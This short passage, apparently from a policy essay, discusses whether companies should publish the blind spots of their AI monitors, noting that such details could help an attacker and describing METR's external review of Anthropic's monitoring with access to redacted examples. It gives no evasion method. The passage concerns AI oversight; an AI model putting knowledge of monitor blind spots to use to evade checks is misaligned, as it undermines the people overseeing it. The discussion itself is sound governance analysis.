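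Some of this would help an attacker, so a company has good reason not to publish its monitor's blind spots, but it can show them to an outside reviewer. METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring depended on examples the public never saw. For the later review of automated research, METR had the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on anything Anthropic had redacted. A reviewer with that access could publish the shares without the details behind them.
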